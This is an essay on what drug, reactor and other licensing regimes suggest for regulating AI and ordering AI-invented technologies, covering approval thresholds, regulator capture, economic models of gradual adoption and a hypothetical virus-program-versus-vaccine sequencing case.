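Staged approval works best when the early stages are cheap and informative. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) had reliable records on 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials over about 30 years. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of them to the FDA for approval. Some of the others were still in development, but companies had abandoned many before the FDA had to make a final decision.

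Two-step reactor licensing lacked this advantage because the final decision came after the owner had paid for the plant. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests placing a decision at the point where the regulator can identify a risk but before the risk has spread. A small drug trial fits this description well. A check just before an AI model's release may come too late because the developer is already using the model.

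Companies also need to know the rules before they invest. The FDA and a drug company normally agree on which outcomes a trial will measure before it begins. Reactor builders in the 1970s had no comparable assurance. But regulators sometimes discover a danger during construction, and fixed rules can keep them from addressing it. A sensible compromise is to make the regulator show that a late change is worth its full cost, including any rebuilding.

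### Deadlines and the power to withdraw

Since 1992, drug companies have paid for extra FDA reviewers in return for deadlines on the agency's decisions. After the agency provisionally found AquaBounty's salmon safe to eat, the company waited five years for a final decision. A deadline would have helped only if the agency also had enough staff to meet it.

The power to withdraw a product helps when the government can act quickly, as it did with Fable 5, but it doesn't work against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

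The FDA can legally withdraw a drug, but the AI Now Institute argues that the agency is much weaker once a drug is on sale. The painkiller Vioxx is an example of how much harm a drug can do before it is withdrawn. Its manufacturer, Merck, voluntarily withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. Carpenter and Ting cite a disputed estimate by an FDA epidemiologist that Vioxx had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths over the previous five years.

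### When to approve and when to keep testing

Suppose the evidence so far gives a drug a probability p of working. Approving it brings a benefit B if it works and does harm H if it doesn't. The regulator should approve if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

or, rearranged, if p is greater than H ÷ (B + H). If the possible benefit is nine times the possible harm, a 10% chance of working is enough. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the regulator needs to be 90% sure.

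The regulator can also wait for another test. Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of working, and approving it would add 1,000 years of healthy life if it works and take away 1,000 if it doesn't. Approving it now gains 200 years on average (600 − 400). A perfect test would let the regulator approve the drug only if it worked, for an average gain of 600 years, so the information from the test is worth 400 years.

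However, suppose each year of waiting loses 100 of the 1,000 years of healthy life the drug would add if it works. Since it has a 60% chance of working, each year of waiting loses 60 years of healthy life on average. The perfect test is worth waiting for if it takes less than about six years and eight months. A real test is sometimes wrong, so it justifies a shorter wait.

The power to withdraw approval can greatly shorten the time a regulator should wait for test results. Suppose that if a drug were useless, doctors would notice soon enough to reduce the harm from 1,000 years to 100. Approving the drug now would gain 560 years on average, and a perfect test would add only 40. The regulator should then wait no more than eight months. Nobody can withdraw an edited embryo or a downloadable AI model, so longer testing is easier to justify for them.

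### Thresholds for different diseases

American drug trials usually allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, whether the disease is mild or fatal. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would do the least total harm for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases. It was 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual figure, and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which makes the usual threshold slightly too lenient for that disease.

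An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on how many patients die and how much disability the others suffer. They valued the side effects of a useless drug at 0.07 per patient for every disease. Leaving aside harm during the trial itself, the expected cost of a decision is

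½ × N × (0.07 × chance of approving a useless drug + severity × chance of rejecting a useful one)

where N is the number of patients with the disease. The ½ comes from an assumption that the drug is equally likely to be useful or useless.

A larger trial makes both errors less likely, but it exposes more volunteers to a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait longer for one that works. Montazerhodjat and Lo therefore chose the threshold and the trial size together.

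| Disease | Severity | Patients in each trial group | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

*Figures from the 2015 version.*

Each trial in the table would have at least a 98% chance of detecting a useful drug, compared with about 80% for a conventional trial. That would be hard to achieve for rarer diseases because the trials need so many patients. The pancreatic cancer trial would need 2,054, about 9% of all Americans with the disease.

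The general idea is persuasive, but the exact thresholds depend on doubtful assumptions. A toxic cancer drug can do far more damage than the average medical treatment, so 0.07 is sometimes too low. An average severity for prostate cancer also covers both men who will never need treatment and men who are dying of the disease.

The assumption that half of all candidates work matters even more. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer work. At a threshold of 27.9%, about 99 useful drugs and about 250 useless ones would pass. The best threshold would then be stricter. Results from earlier trials could give a more realistic starting estimate than 50%. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) endorses the FDA's description of such estimates as information from before the study rather than subjective beliefs.

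### How companies' choices change the errors

These calculations also assume that companies would submit the same drugs whatever the threshold, but a lower threshold would attract weaker applications. Carpenter and Ting studied this problem with a mathematical model of a company and a regulator.

In the model, the company knows more than the regulator about how good its product is. It can run up to two experiments, and the regulator sees the results. A strong product should be approved after one successful experiment and a weak one only after two, but the regulator can't tell them apart. If it approved every product with one success, companies would submit their weak products too. Unless most products are strong, its best policy is to reject some products with only one success, just often enough that submitting the weak ones isn't worthwhile.

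Even a sensible regulator approves some bad products and rejects some good ones. It can discourage companies from submitting the worst products, but it can't reliably screen out those just below the standard.

The regulator's errors also depend on how expensive experiments are for the company. A small company with a weak product may be tempted to skip a costly second experiment and hope for approval. The regulator is therefore more suspicious of small companies' early applications, and approves fewer bad products from them than from large companies. After long testing, the prediction reverses. A small company that has paid for another experiment has shown confidence in its product, so the regulator is more willing to approve it and approves more bad products as a result. Another experiment reveals less about a large company's confidence, because the company can run it cheaply.

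Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions on two sets of drugs. For 196 older drugs, they counted serious label changes after approval. For 1,071 newer drugs, they checked whether other rich countries had withdrawn them. Among drugs from larger companies with long development times, those from the most experienced companies had fewer problems by both measures, as predicted. The evidence on short development times was much weaker, since the predicted effect was statistically significant in only one group, of 18 drugs.

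They also found signs that the faster reviews after 1992 led to fewer bad approvals. This seems to conflict with the finding by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. Both could be true if most reviews improved while the most rushed ones got worse. But the overall improvement was statistically significant only when they defined a bad approval as a drug that had never gone on sale in at least five other rich countries. A company may have had commercial reasons for staying out of those markets.

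### Whether licensing makes companies learn

One of the main lessons of drug regulation, according to the AI Now Institute, is that it produces knowledge. Companies had to study their drugs to get approval, which helped create a field of expertise. FDA staff analyse the data themselves and sometimes disagree with the company. Since 2007 the agency has also had to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs. Doctors can then refuse to prescribe an approved drug, and insurers can refuse to pay for it, if they find the evidence unconvincing.

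AI companies mostly choose their own tests, and they test for dangers more often than for whether a product does what customers expect. The AI Now Institute argues that a regulator can't weigh risks against benefits without evidence of both.

Ada Lovelace Institute based its conclusions on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It attributes the FDA's success to five practices:

- It scrutinises riskier and more novel products more closely.
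- It deals directly with developers from early in the process.
- It can demand almost any relevant information.
- It makes developers prove their case before they can proceed.
- It balances safety against access to new products, which helps it keep public support.

The history of drug regulation partly supports the claim that licensing produces knowledge. After Congress required proof of efficacy in 1962, a review found hundreds of older products ineffective. But licensing can also prevent research, as it did when Squibb gave up its aspirin trial. A licence requirement leads companies to do research only if they think they can get approval at a price they can afford.

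Trials also mainly produce evidence on what the regulator asks about. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA checks whether a product does what its manufacturer claims, which can leave out wider harms. One medical algorithm systematically misjudged Black patients' needs because it relied on past spending on their care. A trial of average accuracy might not reveal this problem.

The two institutes disagree about what should need approval. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style tests suit specific applications better than general models, because nobody can list every use of a general model in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants approval for general models as well, since a fault in one can spread to every product built on it. Testing applications couldn't replace testing general models, or the reverse, because a hacking test on a model wouldn't show whether a hospital's diagnostic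 tool built on it can read an X-ray, and testing the tool wouldn't stop someone from using the model for hacking.

### Capture and favour to large companies

Critics warn that companies will capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. Both institutes take this risk seriously. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. The consultancy McKinsey advised the agency on opioids while working for companies that sold them. AI regulators might also have to rent computing power for their tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell AI themselves.

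These examples show that companies have chances to influence decisions, but not how often they succeed. In the study by Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, lobbying didn't consistently explain why large drug companies got faster approvals.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends compulsory industry fees so that a regulator can afford independent experts, but the AI Now Institute warns that fees give companies leverage and cites an estimate that they fund 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use the money, then reports back on whether it met its deadlines. Legislators could keep the income and reduce the leverage by setting the fees themselves and excluding companies from negotiations over targets.

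The evidence that licensing favours large companies is stronger. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American drug companies with British ones and found that FDA rules had severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American companies, while the largest apparently gained overall.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* predicts the same for AI. Responding to a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, that companies should have to prove advanced models safe before release, the essay argues that start-ups, universities and open-source developers couldn't survive long delays, and that a review as slow as drug development makes no sense for models that last only 10 to 15 months. This is a good objection to a review as long as drug trials but a weaker one to a review of a few weeks, though even a short review is a bigger burden for a company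 with no legal department.

Supporters of licensing reply that approval can help small companies by giving customers a reason to trust an unfamiliar name. The Cato Institute sets out this argument alongside the case against. Approval didn't help AquaBounty in this way.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users, and help in meeting them. Lighter requirements would be risky if a small company built a model capable of serious cyberattacks, since a single malicious user could carry one out. It would be safer to spend public money on tests that any company could use, much as public funding for the Framingham study helped companies developing preventive heart drugs.

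## Whether licensing could set the order of AI-invented technologies

If AI systems make many inventions within a few years, nobody may be able to choose the order of discovery. A government could still choose the order in which it lets people sell or use the results. For example, it could withhold approval for a virus-designing program until a vaccine was ready, even if researchers had the program first. So far, licensing regimes have changed the order of technologies only by accident.

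The premise comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper estimates that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Even in its cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. The large gap between those figures allows for delays from slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, but the scenario is a forecast based on recent trends.

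MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up invention most in fields that depend on reasoning and simulation, such as computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow, as in drug development. Because most software needs no licence and drugs need years of trials, unlicensed inventions would pull further ahead of licensed ones even if no law changed. If invention elsewhere ran at ten times the usual pace, it would make 80 years' worth of progress in the eight years a drug spends in trials and review.

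### What needs a licence today

| Invention | US requirement before sale or use | Typical or recent time |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | FDA approval after staged trials | About 8 years |
| Medical devices | FDA approval for the riskiest, lighter clearance for many others | Months to several years |
| Engineered animals | FDA approval for most | Under 10 years for the pig, 26 for the salmon |
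| Power reactors | NRC permit to build and licence to operate | 14 to 18 months for recent building permits |
| Aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration certificate for the design | Several years |
| New industrial chemicals | Notice to the Environmental Protection Agency | 90 days, sometimes longer |
| Most software, including AI models | None, though some AI models go through voluntary review | |
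| A government's own weapons | No licence from an outside regulator | |
| Molecular manufacturing | None written for it | |
| Brain emulation | None written for it | |

*The times for animals run from the laboratory to approval.*

Congress wrote most of these laws for industries that already existed, so what they cover depends more on the type of product than on how dangerous it is. A company usually doesn't have to run any safety tests on a new industrial chemical before notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 2016, the EPA has had to reach a finding on each new chemical, but it often has little evidence to go on.

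The last two rows are speculative. Molecular manufacturing would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place, like a 3D printer for almost any stable material. If such a machine printed a medicine for sale, the medicine would need approval, but the machine might not. The chemicals law might apply to some of the machine's parts. Brain emulation means running a detailed software copy of a particular brain. Scanning a living patient would probably involve medical regulators, but no regulator has clear authority over running the copy.

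Governments' own weapons are a large gap in licensing because some of the worst hazards would be weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of insect-sized drones that carry poison or explosives, which would be so small that a large aircraft hangar could hold one for every person on Earth.

### A virus-design program and its vaccine

Suppose AI systems produce two inventions in the same month. One is a program that designs harmless viruses to carry gene therapies into cells, but a malicious user could also use it to design a pandemic virus. The other is a vaccine that protects against such a virus. The program counts as ordinary research software, so its maker starts selling it a month later, while the vaccine still has to go through the usual trials.

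| Policy | Program on sale | Vaccine authorised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rules | Month 1 | Month 96 | 95 months without a vaccine |
| Vaccine at Covid-19 speed | Month 1 | Month 11 | 10 months without a vaccine |
| Program held for two years | Month 24 | Month 96 | 72 months without a vaccine |
| Both measures | Month 24 | Month 11 | Vaccine first by 13 months |

Today's rules are each reasonable on their own, but together they put the two inventions in the wrong order. Correcting the order requires both speeding up vaccines and holding back the program. A government that only sped up vaccines would still face ten dangerous months, and one that only held back the program would have to do so for eight years.

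The 13-month lead also depends on discovering the vaccine early enough. If researchers found it three years after the program, it would arrive in month 47 at Covid-19 speed, 23 months after the program went on sale.

Even the Covid-19 timeline may be optimistic. Moderna's trial finished quickly because thousands of Americans were catching the virus every day, and nobody can run such a trial against a virus that isn't circulating. Since 2002, the FDA has been able to approve some products based on evidence of effectiveness in animals when testing effectiveness in people would be unethical, and it would probably have to do so here. Factories would then need months to make enough doses.

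A licence requirement also affects only people who would apply for one. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and a terrorist would not ask permission. Holding back the program helps by making a powerful tool harder to get, but a terrorist might find another.

### Technologies that ordinary rules have stopped

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argues that this kind of restraint is more feasible than many people assume. He is responding to the claim that only a worldwide police state could stop AI development for long. His example is nuclear power in the United States, where no reactor begun after 1978 entered operation until 2023. This happened because ordinary agencies applied ordinary rules, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 what was coming might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse.

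Heninger's other examples include geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere) and human challenge trials for vaccines. Most of the pauses he describes have lasted about 50 years. He argues that innovation in any industry tends to happen in a few cities that took a long time to develop, so if regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. Copying a finished technology is much easier, so a regulator has a better chance of preventing an invention than of preventing its spread.

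This last point is a problem for sequencing, because the inventions would already exist. AI would also weaken the argument about clusters, because a company can copy an AI researcher to any data centre with enough chips, while a group of experienced reactor engineers is hard to move. Heninger acknowledges that AI research is easier to do remotely, but replies that governments can regulate the specialised hardware, which comes from very few companies.

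Geoengineering is also weak evidence of what regulators can do, because scientists and activists stopped most of the research through disapproval, well before Tennessee and Florida banned the practice in 2024 and 2025. Korzekwa reports that papers on the subject increased more than 20-fold within about two years after one prominent climate scientist broke the taboo. A legal requirement would probably have held up better than disapproval did.

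Korzekwa also points out that the risks of most past technologies grew in proportion to how much people built. If rules prevent 95 of 100 planned reactors, they also prevent most of the possible accidents. But a single release of a self-spreading virus could cause a catastrophe, so rules with the same success rate would fail.

### An economic model of gradual adoption

Heninger's cases suggest that governments can hold a technology back. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is about when they should. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have a disastrous flaw. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back.

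Nobody knows at first whether the flaw exists. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely, so waiting provides information. A sector should switch when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × lifetime loss

where μ is the current probability that the flaw exists, λ is the chance that it causes a disaster in a given year if it does, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The lifetime loss is what the sector would lose by being stuck with the new technology, counting later years for less.

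In the economists' example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After 30 years without a disaster, the new technology is 20% more productive and μ has fallen to 5.3%. The chance of getting stuck in a disaster is then about 0.13% a year. If the damage would be twice a sector's output, the lifetime loss is about 135 times the sector's current yearly output with the old technology. The expected loss is 18% of a year's output, slightly less than the 20% gain, so the sector should switch. If the damage would be three times the sector's output, the expected loss is 29% and the sector should wait.

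Applying the same formula to all sectors, with damage ranging from one to five times output, gives the following path.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the flaw exists | Sectors that should have switched (2.6% growth) | Sectors that should have switched (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
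| 60 | 1% | All | All |

If a technology could do more damage than the value of what it produces, then the faster it improves, the more slowly it should eventually spread. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power. Fast growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. Where the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason to switch sooner.

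The model also shows how a government can change the order of adoption. Companies consider only the harm they would suffer themselves. Suppose AI could do damage worth five times its output in social media but only 1.5 times its output in film editing. If the social media company would bear less of the harm than the film company, it will adopt AI first. The same tax on both will delay both but leave them in the wrong order. To reverse the order, the government has to restrict the use of AI in social media until the technology looks safe, while leaving film editing alone. The economists call this a regulatory sandbox.

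Acemoglu and Lensman are cautious about their results, and the figure of 40 to 60 years in particular shouldn't be taken as a guide to AI policy. In their model, society learns about the danger just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. But medical researchers learn mostly from trials, and engineers learned much about reactors by running them. If nobody uses a technology, a long wait may reveal little. Korzekwa makes a similar point about geoengineering, where opponents said nobody had shown it to be safe and also blocked experiments that might have shown it.

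The model also requires the new technology to improve by less than 4% a year, the rate at which people discount the future. Growth could be far faster in the century-in-a-decade scenario, and the formula doesn't work there. The most irreversible uses should probably still come last, but the model can't be used to calculate how long to delay them.

### When the gains are very large

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judge it "unlikely" that regulation would stop AI from raising economic growth above 30% a year. AI that could do most human work might multiply output many times over, and it would also bring military power, so governments would have strong reasons to allow it. Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper as methods improve. By one estimate for computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months, which would cut the cost of training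 to about a tenth in two and a half years. A rule that only a few large companies could break today would then have to be enforced against many small ones.

They expect AI regulation to look more like nuclear arms control than nuclear energy regulation. Arms control has limited the spread of nuclear weapons but hasn't stopped it. Their historical example is England, which banned the export of textile and other machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually gave up the bans.

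This argument is about AI itself and applies less to most things AI might invent, because almost no single drug or material could multiply a country's output. Erdil and Besiroglu also accept that regulation may cause delays, but they doubt it could hold growth down for several decades. The virus program in the example needed a delay of only two years. The argument does apply to inventions with great military value, which are the ones a government would most want to put last.

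Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, explains the pressure to deregulate in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He says that nuclear power and genetically modified crops are poor guides to whether countries would restrict an economy run by AI and robots. France got cheap electricity from its reactors, but it couldn't supply the whole world, and no country lost a war because it had too few civilian power stations. A country that held back an AI and robot economy might forgo a hundredfold rise in income. If the United States refused to allow one, Shulman expects that somewhere like the United Arab Emirates would, and that other countries would then fear falling behind.

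Politicians already make the argument about rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes its use in the American competition with China, including a dismissal of AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership".

Shulman has reasonable hope that the great powers would avoid going at the maximum possible speed. One reason he gives for slowing down is that biological weapons might become effective before defences against them do. But such a slowdown would require the main military powers to agree, whereas a country can restrict reactors on its own.

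Public pressure might also lead governments to approve medicines and vaccines sooner, which is half of the sequencing that the virus example requires. Shulman expects voters to demand faster progress once they know that it could soon cure common diseases. That demand would not help with the other half, which is holding back the program.

### What happened with reactors and vaccines

American reactors fit Heninger's account only partly. Regulation made them much more expensive, but orders collapsed when demand for electricity fell, and coal was about as cheap, so utilities gave up fairly little by not building them. This supports Shulman's view that reactor rules lasted because the temptation to relax them was weak. When data centres began to need far more power, the government sped up construction permits. Licensing also did not stop several governments from building nuclear bombs.

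The White House pressed the FDA to move quickly on Covid-19 vaccines, and Russia had already approved one, but the agency still required a large trial and two months of safety data. It did not wait for the longer follow-up that a full licence normally requires.

These two cases suggest that licensing can survive for decades when a country gives up little by it, and for some months when the stakes are very high. The vaccine case is more relevant to the inventions people would want most. It is also encouraging, since even a few months could let a vaccine that was progressing quickly overtake a hazard. But people had a strong reason to want a vaccine that worked, so the FDA's caution partly served the same goal as the pressure on it, and no rival country gained a lasting military advantage by vaccinating first. Keeping a profitable or militarily useful invention off the market to give others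 time to prepare would be harder.

### What a sequencing regime would need

A government would first need the power to make one approval depend on another. The FDA judges a drug by that drug's risks and benefits, and has no procedure for holding back one product until a different one is ready. In the virus example, a law could say that the program's licence takes effect only after regulators have authorised a vaccine and factories have made 300 million doses. This is better than a fixed two-year wait, which could end before the vaccine is ready. It also gives the program's owner a reason to help pay for the vaccine. If the vaccine fails, the hold could become a permanent ban, so the regulator should have to justify it again every year.

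If officials gave priority to protective technologies, they would need to define "protective" narrowly. A better mask protects its wearer and threatens nobody. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country with a truly effective missile defence system could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, and that its rivals might attack before the system was ready. Officials would also need to publish specific criteria. The criteria for the FDA's national priority vouchers were so broad that almost any drug could qualify.

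Faster review of the protective products officials choose would save only a little time, because most of the delay comes before review. The government would also have to guarantee places in the queue for trials and pay for factories before the results were in, as it did in 2020. Some protective products don't require these measures. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment and installing lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light. A government could buy both in large quantities well before anyone knew which virus to expect.

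The regulator would need far more capacity. Suppose an agency can review 100 applications a year and AI raises the number submitted to 1,000. Even if AI tools let each reviewer handle four times as many, the agency would need two and a half times its present staff. Without the extra staff, the backlog would grow by 600 applications a year.

The effect of that backlog depends on whether the law requires approval or lets work start unless the regulator objects. An overworked FDA doesn't hold up early drug trials, which can start unless it objects, but it does keep finished drugs off the market, because they need its approval. A sequencing regime should let early trials of protective inventions start unless the regulator objects, and require approval for dangerous inventions. If everything needed approval, the backlog would delay vaccines as well as dangerous inventions.

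AI could check calculations, compare an application with earlier ones and look for missing data, but it couldn't shorten a two-month safety follow-up. The same model, or a closely related one, might also design the product, write the application and review it, and so miss the same mistake at all three stages. The agency should use a different model for review and have people check a random sample of its decisions in full.

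Some delays would remain however many reviewers an agency had. MacAskill and Moorhouse complain that the FDA's advisers met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' notice of such meetings may have been the reason. Part of that month passed before Pfizer had applied, so the rule can't explain all of it. Still, if invention ran at ten times its normal pace, about five months' worth of inventions would arrive during a 15-day notice period. Rules on procurement and data privacy may also prevent officials from using the best AI tools, and Congress could change those rules now.

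The hardest part of licensing would be covering new kinds of invention. A broad law could require approval for anything above a certain level of danger, such as anything that can copy itself outside a laboratory. The FDA's wide definition of a drug let it regulate the engineered salmon without a new statute, but the agency took 14 years to settle how to do it. A broad law would need rules on what evidence applicants must submit, or it would deter harmless inventions too.

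Regulators could also control the inputs to a technology that is easy to hide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling advanced chips, much as governments control the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs. That would limit who could run large numbers of AI systems as researchers, but it would restrict a model designing a vaccine as much as one designing a virus. Other inventions would need controls on other inputs, and regulators might not know which inputs to control until the invention appeared.

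Governments would have to prepare much of this in advance. Shulman notes that even a system for tracking AI chips would need years of work on technology, enforcement and treaties, and AI might be advancing far faster by then. In a second interview with 80,000 Hours, he also argues that a pause in AI development would do more good late than early, and would win more political support once AI's abilities were obvious. By the same reasoning, a government should pass the law early but save its longest holds for the few inventions that most need them.

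Even a well-prepared regime would have little power over an invention that another country was willing to allow. It would have even less over dangerous knowledge, such as a short description of how to make a virus more deadly, because anyone who has read it can use it. A government's own weapons would need a separate arrangement, since an ordinary regulator can't overrule an army. A legislature could refuse to fund them, or rival governments could sign a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them, so a treaty would need a way to check that governments complied.
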